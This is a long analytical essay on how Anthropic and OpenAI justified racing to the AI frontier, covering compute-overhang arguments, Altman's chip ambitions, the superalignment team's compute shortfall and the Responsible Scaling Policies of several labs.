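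Anthropic may have left China out of the essay because it was writing for researchers. Jack Clark, who led its policy team, was asked in the forum discussion why the essay did not cover the team's work. He replied that the essay was already long and that the company wanted to keep the focus on safety. He described the team's work as teaching policymakers how AI abilities grow with scale, pressing for better ways to measure and test models, and answering officials' questions. He did not mention China either. A forum comment is not a full record of what Clark told officials, but this omission makes it less likely that the company had a developed argument about China and left it out of the essay only for length.

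Matuschak also noted that Anthropic had described two sources of danger, systems with the wrong goals and social disruption, but had largely ignored what he called "bad people doing bad things", which worried him more at the time. The later claim that democracies must lead relies heavily on this third danger, because an authoritarian government could do great harm with an AI system that obeyed it perfectly.

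The 2023 essay said that if safety proved easy, Anthropic might shift its efforts to helping policymakers with the structural risks of advanced AI, which would then be among the biggest remaining risks. Anthropic's later emphasis on competition between states would follow from this reasoning only if the company had first learned that safety was easy.

### What Anthropic told investors

In April 2023, a month after the essay, TechCrunch reported on a pitch deck that Anthropic had prepared for investors. According to AIwire's summary, *AI Startup Anthropic Pursues $5B Investment for OpenAI Showdown* (2023), the company wanted to raise as much as $5 billion over two years, compete with OpenAI and enter more than a dozen industries. It planned to build "Claude-Next", a model ten times more powerful than any then available, within 18 months for about $1 billion. Anthropic wrote that such models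 "could begin to automate large portions of the economy". It believed that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles".

Claude-Next, the model Anthropic was planning, was probably a smaller increase in compute than the headlines suggested. Anthropic estimated that training it would take about 10^25 calculations, which TechCrunch called several orders of magnitude more than the biggest existing models. A commenter in *Anthropic is further accelerating the arms race*, a discussion on the LessWrong forum, pointed out that Minerva, a Google model from 2022, had used about 3 × 10^24 and that one estimate for GPT-4 was 2 × 10^25. By those figures, Claude-Next would have needed about three times as much compute as Minerva and half as much as GPT-4. Another commenter thought Anthropic was "just" keeping pace with its rivals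 and called the competition an "arms jog".

Anthropic's prediction about the leaders is harder to reconcile with the essay. It appeared in a request for money, and it gives people a reason to invest only if they expect Anthropic to be one of the leaders. This weakens the possible defence that the prediction described the industry without committing Anthropic to winning. In a later debate, a commenter offered a better defence, that Anthropic might have meant to get too far ahead of new entrants for them to catch up, while staying level with or behind OpenAI. Another replied that "anyone" would naturally include OpenAI. The first commenter's reading is possible, but nothing in the deck's wording suggests it.

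The two documents make better sense as steps in one argument. If safety research requires frontier models, and companies that fall behind after 2026 can never catch up, then a safety-minded lab has to be among the leaders by 2026 or give up its purpose. The same premises explain why Anthropic needed billions of dollars. On this reading, Anthropic was sincere in both documents.

The combination leaves almost no room for the caution in the essay. A company that believes the leaders will soon be out of reach cannot safely wait for others to go first, as Anthropic had done with Claude in 2022, or easily halt alone if the evidence becomes discouraging. Anthropic had told researchers that it did not want to speed up progress, while it was telling investors that being early would bring a lasting advantage. It did not make the claim about a lasting advantage in the essay, so the essay's readers could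 not weigh it. The claim that a lead can become permanent later reappeared in the case for a democratic lead, applied to countries instead of companies.

Anthropic wrote the two documents at about the same time for different readers and gave each group the part of the argument likely to persuade it, which explains much of the difference between them. Anthropic already had commercial ambitions in 2021, as Amodei's remarks that year showed. But in the essay, the company discussed the danger of moving too fast at length without mentioning that it was seeking billions of dollars to move faster.

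### Would Anthropic make the race worse?

Some of the first objections came before Claude's wide release. In *Dear Anthropic people, please don't release Claude*, an anonymous writer feared that a release would speed up a race between Google, an investor in Anthropic, and Microsoft, an investor in OpenAI. Other forum users disliked the post, and the writer deleted most of it, but the worry was reasonable. VentureBeat quoted an internal email in which a Microsoft executive wrote that the first company to introduce a product often wins in the long run simply because it started first, and that "sometimes the difference is measured in weeks."

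According to the job-seeker's account, Anthropic's staff had two answers. They thought OpenAI already intended to advance as fast as it could, so a new competitor would not make it hurry more. They also argued that Anthropic might draw away investors and customers who would otherwise have funded OpenAI. The Microsoft email counts against the first answer, since it shows that at least one executive at OpenAI's main backer thought a few weeks' lead could matter. The second answer holds only if the total money going into AI stays roughly fixed. The job-seeker raised the possibility that impressive new models would instead increase investors' enthusiasm for every AI lab.

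The same staff gave a fuller answer to Matuschak's complaint that the essay ignored incentives. They said that Anthropic's leaders had given investors very little influence over internal decisions and planned a structure that would put the mission ahead of profit. They also said that the company tried to hire people who took the risks seriously, and that employees could question whether to deploy a system or publish a paper. When a commenter asked how much such doubts could change, the author replied that the team had sometimes delayed a decision until it had addressed them, but that it was hard to tell whether this had changed the decision.

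Some critics thought these safeguards could not replace trust in the people running the company. Matuschak quoted Oliver, of Lightcone, who summarised the plan as "the good guys" being more careful than everyone else when AI became dangerous. He did not think this was bound to fail, but he thought it depended on the character of Anthropic's leaders, which he felt only slightly better able to judge than that of the people who had run FTX. Without that trust, he saw Anthropic as just another competitor in an arms race. The job-seeker was more hopeful and thought the company might change its whole strategy if its staff made a credible case against advancing capabilities. The author added that nobody had tested this, and that people who chose to work at Anthropic probably already agreed with its strategy.

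## OpenAI's case for gradual release, and what its chip plans did to it, 2022 to 2024

While Anthropic was keeping the first Claude for research, OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public. Three months later, on 24 February 2023, Altman explained in *Planning for AGI and beyond* why a company that feared AGI should release its models. He argued that society would cope better with many small steps than with one large one, and that AGI would be safer if it came soon, before the world had accumulated much spare computing power. Within a year he was looking for investors to help produce far more computing power.

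### Many small steps

Altman expected powerful AI to speed up change of every kind, and he wanted people to meet it in stages. OpenAI would release increasingly powerful models so that users could learn what each one did well and badly, governments would have time to write rules, and the company could correct its mistakes "while the stakes are relatively low". He noted that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong, so planning without this experience would be very difficult. OpenAI would change course if releases began to do more harm than good, and he listed "accelerating an unsafe race" among the possible harms. He did not say how the company would tell when the harms had begun to outweigh the benefits.

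This is the gradual-deployment argument. Eight months later, a presentation on the U.S. Department of Energy's website (2023) repeated the passage.

The argument for gradual release is a good reason to release models instead of developing them in secret, but a poor reason to develop them quickly. In *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander pointed out that a company strictly following the argument would release one model, wait until society had adapted and safety researchers had learned all they could, and only then release another. OpenAI had instead released ChatGPT in November 2022 and helped Microsoft launch its Bing chatbot in February 2023, and it was about to announce GPT-4.

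Alexander guessed at an unstated premise. Suppose careful developers are two years ahead of careless ones, "usually some combination of Mark Zuckerberg and China". Slowing down now would use up that lead and give researchers two more years to study how to stop chatbots from saying bad words, while slowing down when dangerous systems are close would give them two years to study those systems, which is more useful. On this reasoning, the careful developers should hurry now and slow down later. Alexander doubted that anyone could keep such a lead, since Google, Facebook and Anthropic had comparable language models within months of OpenAI's.

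Altman's essay only touches on this reasoning. He warned that an autocratic regime with a decisive lead in superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) could do grievous harm, as could a misaligned AI. But he did not use the risk of an autocratic lead to justify OpenAI's speed.

Some evidence suggests that OpenAI worried about its pace. In *Sam Altman*, a LessWrong discussion of the essay, one reader mentioned a section of the GPT-4 paper on how the company had postponed the release to reduce acceleration. Such a delay costs money, so it counts in OpenAI's favour. Another reader thought that ChatGPT had already sped up the race massively and made cooperation between companies harder. If so, one of the conditions Altman had set for changing course was arguably already met when he wrote it.

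### Why spare computing power matters

A compute overhang is computing capacity that exists but that AI developers have not yet used. Once someone finds out how to use it, AI can improve suddenly, without waiting for more chips. Similarly, the World Wide Web spread rapidly because computers were already common in homes and offices, and many were already networked (Second Thoughts, *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*, 2026).

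Altman wrote that many people at OpenAI thought the safest combination was "short timelines and slow takeoff speeds". A timeline is the time until AGI arrives, and takeoff is the progress from AGI to far more capable systems. He expected an early AGI to leave less of an overhang, which would slow the takeoff and give researchers more time to solve safety problems by experiment. He also thought shorter timelines would make coordination easier, but did not explain why.

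The reasoning confused some readers. One LessWrong commenter thought Altman had it backwards, because if AGI came very soon, developers would not yet have bought all the compute they could afford and could still expand suddenly by buying more. Another replied that Altman must have been comparing an early AGI with a delayed one, since if everyone stopped work for ten years, chips would improve so much that AGI might run on a small cluster or even a laptop.

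Suppose, to use invented numbers, that training the first human-level system takes 100 units of compute, training a dangerously superhuman one takes 1,000, and the best-equipped developer has 25 units today.

| | Human-level system | Superhuman system | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers keep going, compute doubles every year | after 2 years | after 5.3 years | 3.3 years |
| Developers stop for six years, compute doubles every year | after 6 years | after 6 years | almost none |
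| Developers keep going, compute quadruples every year | after 1 year | after 2.7 years | 1.7 years |

After six years of doubling, the developers who stopped have 1,600 units, enough to build the human-level and superhuman systems at once. Their pause delays the superhuman system by only about eight months, and it takes away more than three years in which researchers could have studied the human-level one. On these numbers, Altman's case for starting early is strong.

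The case is weaker if chip production depends on demand from AI developers. The table assumes that compute keeps doubling while they pause. But in February 2024 Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, reported quarterly revenue nearly four times that of a year earlier, mainly because of customers building AI. Had they stopped buying, much of that growth would probably have stopped, and a pause would have left a smaller overhang than Altman feared.

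The illustration also leaves out better methods, which let developers do more with the same chips. Alexander suggested that OpenAI's reasoning might extend to these. If researchers find the easy improvements now, compute, which grows slowly and conspicuously, will be the bottleneck by the time dangerous systems arrive. Otherwise, an early AI might find those improvements itself and become far more capable before anyone noticed. He was not convinced that hurrying was worth the lost time. The safety researchers he had talked to already had as much work as they could handle with existing models, and one said that the arguments for acceleration had made sense five years earlier, when there was almost nothing to experiment on.

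A reader commenting on Astral Codex Ten attributed the overhang to neural networks needing far more compute to train than to run. The machines that trained a human-level system could therefore run a great many copies of it afterwards, so the jump could be larger than one would expect from the training figures alone.

### The search for chips

In January 2024, Fortune (2024) reported that Altman was seeking billions of dollars for a network of chip factories. Talks with G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, had focused on $8 billion to $10 billion. Altman believed that the industry had to act at once to have enough chips near the end of the decade.

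The next report described much larger sums. Altman was talking to investors, including the government of the United Arab Emirates, about a project that might need $5 trillion to $7 trillion, according to the Wall Street Journal article reproduced in OODA Loop's *Sam Altman Seeks Trillions of Dollars to Reshape Business of Chips* (2024). The project was meant to remove constraints on OpenAI's growth, including the scarcity of AI chips. Fortune (2024) calculated that $7 trillion was 13 times the world's chip sales in 2023.

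That headline figure was misleading. The Information's *No, Sam Altman Isn't Raising Trillions of Dollars For Chips* reported that Altman had privately described it as the total that all participants would need to invest over several years, including land and power for data centres. Altman dodged a question about the sum at a conference that month. Liedtke (2024), in *Sam Altman, Intel CEO Pat Gelsinger blown away by AI boom*, quoted him as saying that the "kernel of truth" was that the world would need many more AI chips, and that he did not yet have numbers.

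Altman's chip plan conflicts with the overhang argument whatever the exact sum. Lovely noted in *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy* that even one percent of $7 trillion would nearly double the previous year's spending on chipmaking equipment. Altman had wanted AGI to arrive before compute became plentiful, but he was now proposing to make compute plentiful. In 2023 he had also suggested that the leading developers might at some point need to agree to limit how fast the compute used for new models grew.

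Altman's safest combination was short timelines and a slow takeoff, and more chips would have shortened the timelines but sped up the takeoff. In the table's last row, faster chip production brings the human-level system forward by a year and cuts the time for studying it roughly in half. No overhang forms there, because developers use each chip as it arrives. One would form if factories produced chips faster than developers could use them. But the reason to avoid an overhang was to slow the takeoff, and extra chips speed it up whether or not an overhang forms.

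The likely timing made this worse. A network of factories takes years to build, so most of the chips would have come towards the end of the decade, and OpenAI had written in July 2023 that superintelligence could arrive before the decade was over.

OpenAI does not seem to have answered Lovely's criticism, but Altman gave other reasons for wanting chips. He wrote on X that more factories, energy and data centres were critical to economic competitiveness (The Decoder, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman aims to build trillion-dollar AI chip infrastructure*). In an interview the following month, he predicted that compute would be "the currency of the future" (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Sam Altman*).

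In *Sam Altman's chip ambitions undercut OpenAI's safety*, the LessWrong discussion of Lovely's article, a commenter who worked on AI chips tried to defend the plan on safety grounds, arguing that developers learn from each model as they scale up and may find any dangers before the hardware can support superintelligence. That is a fair reply to people who expect danger to appear without warning, but it is a weaker defense of the chip plan, because faster hardware progress leaves developers less time to act on what they find. Another participant complained that the debate had drifted into whether to pause AI research, and tried to bring it back to whether Altman should be building chip factories.

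OpenAI's building plans kept growing. In January 2025 OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle announced Stargate, a plan to invest up to $500 billion in American data centres over four years. By September Altman was defending $850 billion of planned construction. He responded to financial worries by saying that some investors would lose money by building too much and others by building too little, according to Newsio's *Sam Altman on OpenAI's $850 billion in planned buildouts* (2025). He also wrote on his blog that increasing compute was "the literal key to increasing revenue". That explanation matches the purpose reported in February 2024 much better than the overhang argument.

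### The superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a safety team to work on alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend. The team would focus on systems much smarter than humans, and Sutskever, then chief scientist, would lead it with Jan Leike, the head of alignment. OpenAI aimed to solve the problem within four years and promised the team 20 percent of the compute the company had "secured to date" (*Introducing Superalignment*, 2023).

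OpenAI said it had no way to control a superintelligent AI. People train current models by judging their answers, and they could not reliably judge the answers of a much smarter system. OpenAI planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a human one. To do this, OpenAI would use AI systems to help people evaluate other AI systems, search automatically for bad behaviour, and deliberately train some misaligned models to check whether its tests caught them. It would then run the automated researcher using vast amounts of compute.

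This plan contains perhaps the best safety argument for buying more chips, although OpenAI does not appear to have made that argument. In the period between human-level and superhuman AI, extra chips could run more automated safety researchers as well as train stronger models. The result would depend on the share OpenAI gave to safety, and its public promise of 20 percent indicated how much it intended to give.

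Kahn (2024) interviewed six people familiar with the team for *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*. They said OpenAI never came close to delivering that share and that executives routinely refused the team's requests for more compute. One said nobody had ever explained how to calculate the 20 percent. It might have meant a fifth every year for four years, or a small amount at first and most of it in the fourth year.

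OpenAI could have pointed out that it had promised the compute to the problem and expected other teams to contribute, so the superalignment team was not necessarily entitled to all of it. But OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment, and dissolving the team after ten months made it hard to believe that the compute would be delivered later. The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered a fifth of only the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If OpenAI's total then quadrupled, the pledge would amount to 5 percent of it.

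Sutskever and Leike resigned within days of each other in May 2024, and OpenAI reassigned the remaining staff, about 25 people. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled for compute. Five of Kahn's sources supported his account and said the shortage worsened after November 2023, when Sutskever voted with the board to fire Altman, who then returned. Another said the shortage had existed from the start. If so, Altman's firing and return do not explain why OpenAI missed its target. All the sources were anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or their shares, but their accounts largely agree with what Leike said publicly.

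Altman and Brockman thanked Leike and said OpenAI had to keep "elevating our safety work to match the stakes of each new model". They proposed to focus more on testing models under development, with "a very tight feedback loop", and less on theories about how to make future systems safe. Altman had used nearly the same phrase about feedback in 2023 to explain gradual deployment. OpenAI had created the superalignment team because it thought learning from current models would not be enough for systems that people could not supervise, but after losing the team, its leaders returned to that method.

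### What became of the overhang argument

OpenAI does not appear ever to have withdrawn the overhang argument. When it added a note to the 2023 essay on 28 October 2025, it described only the information about its corporate structure as outdated. In that essay, Altman had written that OpenAI's original thinking about openness was wrong and explained what it now believed instead. In February 2024, Lovely asked him to say whether he had also changed his mind about overhangs, but he does not seem to have answered publicly.

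OpenAI still believed in gradual steps. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* reported that the company now saw AGI as a continuous development and blamed its "outsized caution" over GPT-2 on its earlier expectation of a sudden breakthrough. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objected that the staged release of GPT-2 had already followed the gradual approach. A company that no longer expects a sudden jump has less reason to fear an overhang, which may explain its chip plans. But OpenAI does not seem to have made that connection itself, and Altman was already seeking money for chip factories while the 2023 essay was still its published view.

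Altman kept adding reasons for wanting compute. In a July 2024 newspaper article, he tied building data centres to keeping democracies ahead of authoritarian states. In February 2025 he suggested giving everyone on Earth a "compute budget" to spread the benefits of AGI widely, as SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman pledges more openness as OpenAI works toward AGI* (2025) reported.

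## Anthropic moves to the frontier: Claude 3 and the race to the top, 2023 to 2024

In September 2023, two months after OpenAI promised a fifth of its compute to superalignment, Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). The policy contained the commitments, checkable by outsiders, that Anthropic had announced in its March essay. It set conditions for stopping the training of stronger models but did not limit how far ahead of its rivals Anthropic could go. Six months later, Anthropic released Claude 3 and claimed to lead the field, which surprised people who thought it had promised to stay behind.

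### How the first RSP worked

Anthropic (2023) limited the policy to catastrophes, meaning thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that an AI model directly caused and that would not have happened without it. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous germs.

| Level | What the model can do | Main precautions |
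|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | Nothing that could cause a catastrophe (a chess program, a language model from 2018) | None |
| ASL-2 | Early signs of dangerous abilities, but little practical help beyond a search engine (Claude 2) | Regular tests for ASL-3, basic security, training to refuse harmful requests |
| ASL-3 | Substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse, or acts autonomously at a low level | Security that criminals are unlikely to defeat; no release if expert testers can extract seriously dangerous help |
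| ASL-4 and above | Not yet defined | Anthropic to define them before training an ASL-3 model |

Anthropic had to put the security for a given level in place before it trained a model at that level, and the other safeguards before anyone used the model. If its ability to build models got ahead of its ability to protect them, it would "pause the scaling" or delay release.

Testing a model in the middle of training is slow, so Anthropic built in a margin. It set its tests to trigger at about a sixth of the effective compute at which it expected real danger. Effective compute counts better training methods as well as more chips. Anthropic would repeat the tests whenever effective compute had quadrupled, so a model just below the trigger at one test could reach only about two-thirds of the dangerous level by the next. If abrupt jumps in ability took roughly tenfold increases in compute, as staff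 had said in March, the margin was reasonable, but it might not catch a faster jump.

If a test triggered before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would stop training and investigate. It could resume without the new safeguards only if it found that the test had been too cautious, and only after writing better tests and revising the policy. One critic complained that Anthropic had not specified who would decide whether an alarm was false, even though the company might lose a great deal of profit if it was real. The complaint is partly fair, because the policy gave no outsider a say in the analysis, although the board had to approve any revision after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic had set up to protect its mission.

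Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, a real answer to the complaint that a company dependent on investors could never stop. In a footnote, it ruled out treating a dangerous model as acceptable because other companies' models were just as dangerous. But it could "envisage a substantial loosening" of the rules if a clearly bad actor, such as a rogue state, was scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. It would first consult governments and make its case in public as far as possible. Anthropic did not name a country, and the emergency it described was far more extreme than the ordinary competition with China that it later used as a justification.

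### A different reason to hold back

In 2022 Anthropic had kept Claude private because it was ahead of the models the public could use. Under the RSP, the decision to release a model depended on whether it was too dangerous for Anthropic's current safeguards. The two rules can lead to opposite decisions. If a new model were far better than anything else on sale but still at ASL-2, Anthropic should hold it back by its 2022 reasoning but could release it under the RSP. If a model could help terrorists build a weapon and a rival had just released one like it, the 2022 reasoning would no longer justify waiting, but the RSP would forbid release without safeguards.

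The RSP was therefore stricter about danger and looser about speed. That trade-off is defensible, since how dangerous a model is matters more than how it ranks against others. But it doesn't address the earlier worry that an impressive release would make rivals hurry. Even if Claude is secured against theft, a rival with worse safeguards could still respond to its release by moving faster.

Anthropic was open about part of this, writing that its goal was "not to prohibit development" of more dangerous models but to make their use safe. It did not write that the RSP replaced an earlier intention to stay behind the best public models. One reader who believed Anthropic had that intention had understood the policy to mean that any scaling would be responsible and that Anthropic would remain at or behind the frontier. The policy's text is equally consistent with that reading and the one Anthropic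 acted on.

### What Anthropic claimed for Claude 3

Anthropic announced Claude 3 on 4 March 2024, in three sizes called Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. In the announcement, reprinted by AIwire (2024), the company described Opus as "leading the frontier of general intelligence". It justified pushing the boundaries of AI capabilities with the hypothesis that "being at the frontier of AI development is the most effective way to steer" the technology towards good outcomes for society.

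Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family* (2024), the technical description that accompanied the release, compared Opus with GPT-4:

| Test | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA) | 50.4% | 35.7% |
| Programming in Python (HumanEval) | 84.9% | 67.0% |
| Mathematical problem solving (MATH) | 61% | 52.9% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 86.8% | 86.4% |

Most of these GPT-4 scores were for the original version, which was a year old. Anthropic acknowledged in a footnote that researchers had reported higher scores for a newer version, GPT-4 Turbo. A reader who collected the published results found GPT-4 Turbo ahead of Opus on every test with figures for both. Nobody had published a Turbo score on GPQA, where Opus had its biggest advantage. People who tried both models mostly thought Opus was level with the best GPT-4 or slightly better. Even so, Willison (2024),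 in *The new Claude 3 model family from Anthropic*, called it "a really big deal", because no other model had consistently beaten GPT-4 in the year since its release. He also noted that Anthropic had reported the scores itself.

Claude 3 reached the frontier but did not advance it far. Anthropic placed all three models at ASL-2, so the RSP did not require it to delay their release.

### Promise or impression

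Some people thought that Anthropic had ruled out such a release. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, came away from talking to Amodei believing that the company had a "commitment to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist on AI, then described a long conversation he had with Amodei in late October 2022, about a month before ChatGPT appeared. As he understood it, Anthropic would build models at or beyond the frontier for safety research but release only "second-best models" to the public. It would catch up only after someone else raised the standard, which would keep it relevant without feeding the race. Gwern thought the releases of Claude 1 and Claude 2 fitted that policy, since GPT-4 remained clearly stronger than both.

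Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, remembered things differently. When he tried to understand the company's strategy before joining, he never concluded that it would refuse to advance the state of the art. He described the earlier strategy as "more amorphous", with Anthropic thinking carefully about when to release models and improving them for safety. By March 2024, he wrote, the strategy was to make commitments in the RSP that kept Anthropic from contributing to catastrophe, and to scale within them. Other employees later told a critic that staying behind had never been an explicit commitment, though it might have been a general aim a couple of years earlier. But one participant in the debate had heard people at or close to Anthropic say that the company would not advance the state of the art.

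Amodei's public remarks fall somewhere between these accounts. In a podcast interview before Claude's release, he said that Anthropic should not race ahead or build much bigger models than other organisations, and should do its safety work on models "reasonably close to state of the art". This suggests Anthropic was content to be slightly behind, but the remarks were not a commitment about releases.

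Defenders made two good points. Moskovitz's word "meaningfully" allows a model released a year after GPT-4 and roughly equal to it, so Claude 3 may not have broken even the promise he thought he had heard. And no commercial lab with hundreds of staff and billions in investment was likely to keep a promise never to lead, so anyone who relied on one was engaging in wishful thinking. The first point stopped applying in June 2024, when Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet and said that it outperformed competitors' models. The second is a reason to doubt that Anthropic could have kept a promise, but it does not show whether Amodei made one.

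The 2023 pitch deck, which predicted that the leaders would soon be out of reach, sharpened the dispute. A critic thought that if Amodei had promised some people restraint while telling investors he hoped for an insurmountable lead, one of the statements must have been a lie. Gwern disagreed, arguing that a company can be too far ahead to catch while releasing only its second-best model, because any newcomer knows that the leader could cut prices or release its better model. That removes the strict contradiction, but it makes the pitch rather odd, since investors would have been funding a company that had decided never to sell the best product it could.

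Breaking a promise is wrong in itself, but people who form a wrong impression have less to complain of unless the company knew about it and gained from it. Anthropic gained from the impression that it would stay behind the frontier, because people who feared a race were more willing to fund the company, defend it or work there if they believed this. Amodei, its chief executive, was an early source of the impression, so it is hard to believe he was unaware of it. The accounts do not show that he meant to mislead anyone. They fit best with the explanation that he sincerely described a working policy in 2022, some listeners took it to be permanent, and Anthropic dropped it once ChatGPT had changed the market.

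Critics asked Anthropic to say clearly whether it now meant to push the frontier, and to explain the change if there had been one. Individual employees answered, but the company does not appear to have published a reply. OpenAI had explained its own change of mind about openness in 2023.

### How a race to the top should work

Anthropic's positive case for being at the frontier was that a successful, careful company would change how the others behaved. The argument has four steps:

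1. Anthropic adopts a safety practice that costs something and still sells models as good as its rivals'.
2. Customers, job applicants and regulators prefer it for that reason.
3. Rivals copy the practice to avoid losing business, staff or political goodwill.
4. Anthropic no longer stands out, so it has to adopt something better, and the standard rises again.

The race-to-the-top argument requires Anthropic to have a strong model first. Rivals would not copy a careful company whose product was useless, since they could say that safety had made it fail. The argument therefore gives Anthropic a reason to sell frontier models, which the frontier-access argument did not.

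Anthropic described a second mechanism when it announced the RSP. A company that has to solve safety problems before it may train its next model will spend money on solving them. If all the leading labs adopted such a rule, their competition to build stronger models would also drive safety research. The reward is permission to continue, so the mechanism does not depend on customers caring about safety. But it requires rivals to adopt the rule and to treat it as binding when a competitor is about to overtake them.

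Customers are the weakest part of the first mechanism because they reward reliability more readily than protection against disaster. A business can tell whether a model follows instructions and avoids embarrassing answers, and may pay more for one that does, but it cannot easily tell whether the developer's security would stop a criminal gang. Most of the people a catastrophe would harm are also not customers. Job applicants can judge more, and the best evidence for the mechanism concerns them. Leike, who had led OpenAI's superalignment team, joined Anthropic within weeks of resigning in May 2024. But recruits respond to a company's reputation as well as its practices, and Anthropic's reputation rested partly on the belief that it would not race.

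Amodei told Time magazine in 2024 that he was trying to "pull the ecosystem in a direction where everyone can be the good guy", and he hoped that voluntary policies would eventually inspire binding rules. That year a California bill, SB 1047, would have required the largest developers to write safety plans and follow them. Anthropic objected to letting the state enforce standards before any harm had occurred. It argued that the field was too new for anyone to know the best practices, and said the first product launch under its own RSP had exposed many ambiguities in the policy. After legislators accepted most of its requested changes, Anthropic told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but did not formally endorse it. The governor vetoed the bill. Anthropic's objection about immature standards was reasonable, but a company that wants others to copy its policy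 has less reason to object when a law would make them do it, and Anthropic had asked for a version with much weaker enforcement.

### Did OpenAI and Google DeepMind copy the RSP?

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework, marked as a beta version, in December 2023. Google DeepMind followed with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

| | Anthropic, September 2023 | OpenAI, December 2023 | Google DeepMind, May 2024 |
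|---|---|---|---|
| Dangers | Weapons and cyberattacks, autonomy | Weapons, cyberattacks, autonomy, persuasion | Biological misuse, cyberattacks, autonomy, AI research |
| Tests after effective compute grows | 4-fold | 2-fold | 6-fold, as an aim |
| If safeguards are not enough | Stop training until they are | No release above "medium" risk, no further development above "high" | Put the model on hold, or take other steps such as more precise tests |

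The three companies' policies were very similar. Each company set danger thresholds in advance, tested for them as effective compute grew, and tied precautions to the results. OpenAI promised to test twice as often as Anthropic for a given increase in compute, as one would expect in a race to the top. But OpenAI and Google DeepMind made weaker promises to stop than Anthropic did. OpenAI could continue developing a model it rated "high" risk, Google DeepMind left itself alternatives to a pause, and neither promised to plan its finances to allow for one.

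Two common causes are more likely than the RSP to have led to the other labs' policies, although the dates allow either explanation. One is ARC Evals, a non-profit group that tests models for dangerous abilities. Anthropic credited it with originating the wider responsible scaling framework that inspired the RSP, and OpenAI had given it access to GPT-4 before that model's release. The other is government pressure. Before its AI safety summit in November 2023, the British government asked the leading labs to publish their safety policies and recommended "responsible capability scaling". Anthropic replied with *Responsible Capability Scaling*, in which it described its commitment to pause and said it hoped all frontier developers would adopt such policies. Days before the same summit, OpenAI announced that it was forming a preparedness team and would write a policy. Google DeepMind published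 its framework days before the next summit, in Seoul, where sixteen companies promised to have one.

Anthropic probably had some influence. It showed that a company with a competitive product could accept such a policy, and it gave rivals a concrete text to imitate or improve on. But nothing suggests that OpenAI acted because customers were leaving for a safer competitor, as the first mechanism requires. The idea for such policies came largely from an outside group that built no frontier models, and governments took it up.

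OpenAI adopted most of the RSP's structure in December 2023, before Claude 3 was released, when Anthropic's best public model was clearly weaker than GPT-4. If the RSP did influence OpenAI, it did so while Anthropic was behind. The example therefore supports having a serious lab near the frontier, but gives little support for having that lab lead.

The standard did not keep rising either. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced the first version of its policy with the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), which it said would make risk governance "proportional, iterative, and exportable". Anthropic dropped the promise to define each safety level before training models at the level below, without mentioning this in its announcement. Later versions also omitted the promise to plan financially for a pause, without explanation. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*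 reported that Anthropic had still not published a definition of ASL-4 when it released its first model under ASL-3 protections in May 2025. Anthropic said it had ruled out that the model needed ASL-4. Some of the original promises may have been impractical, but a leader that quietly removes its hardest promises also sets an example. In the 2026 rewrite, Anthropic loosened the commitment to pause as well.

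### One more strong competitor

The opposite reading is that Anthropic's success mainly made everyone hurry. One commenter found Opus only slightly better than GPT-4 but expected to switch anyway, and could easily imagine an internal OpenAI email urging staff to move faster before too many customers did the same. This mechanism is more direct than the race to the top. A lab can see at once that it is losing subscribers to a better model, but it may never lose a sale over a competitor's careful security.

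Anthropic's defenders again argued that it drew money away from less careful developers, though one of them conceded that most of that money would otherwise have gone to other AI start-ups or Google's internal projects, not to OpenAI. They also argued, reasonably, that the leading labs were already racing hard without Anthropic's help, since Google had announced Gemini 1.5 Pro the month before Claude 3 and OpenAI was working on GPT-4's successors. Nobody can observe what OpenAI would have done if Claude 3 had stayed private, and there is no public evidence of such an email. Claude 3 probably added some pressure, but it is very hard to tell how much.

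Both readings could be true, because the labs could copy one another's safety policies and still speed up. A policy based on thresholds does not slow a lab whose models are below them, and Anthropic reported no pause under the RSP in 2023 or 2024. It did pay for tests and security work, and it had warned from the start that the ASL-3 rules might not constrain it for a year or two. Its conduct in these years therefore cannot show how much it would have given up to follow the policy.

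In *Anthropic announces new SOTA Claude 3*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter accepted that Anthropic might need to stay in the race but wrote that "RSPs are nice, but not sufficient." The commenter said the company could also call on governments to enforce a worldwide pause, seek agreements with other labs to slow down, and warn the public that AI might soon automate all office jobs. Another replied that a company calling for a pause would put off its investors. If so, the money that kept Anthropic at the frontier also limited what it could safely ask for, which weakens the claim that the frontier is the best place from which to steer AI development.

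### What Anthropic gave as evidence

In a 2023 interview, the year before Claude 3, Amodei came closest to citing evidence for Anthropic's change of position. He said that Anthropic had not caused the acceleration of late 2022 and early 2023, and that Google's reaction might have been ten times more important than anything else. Once the ecosystem had changed, he said, Anthropic "did a lot of things to stay on the frontier". The events he described were real and came before Anthropic's change. They also weakened the case for holding back, because a lab that waits to avoid starting a race gains much less by waiting once others have started it.

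That evidence supports keeping up with other labs, but Anthropic claimed to be leading them. In March 2024 it justified this larger step only with what it called a hypothesis, and it gave no measure of whether its presence had made other labs safer or merely faster. It could have cited OpenAI's new framework, then less than three months old, but that would have raised the question of why Anthropic needed a leading model if it could influence other labs without one.

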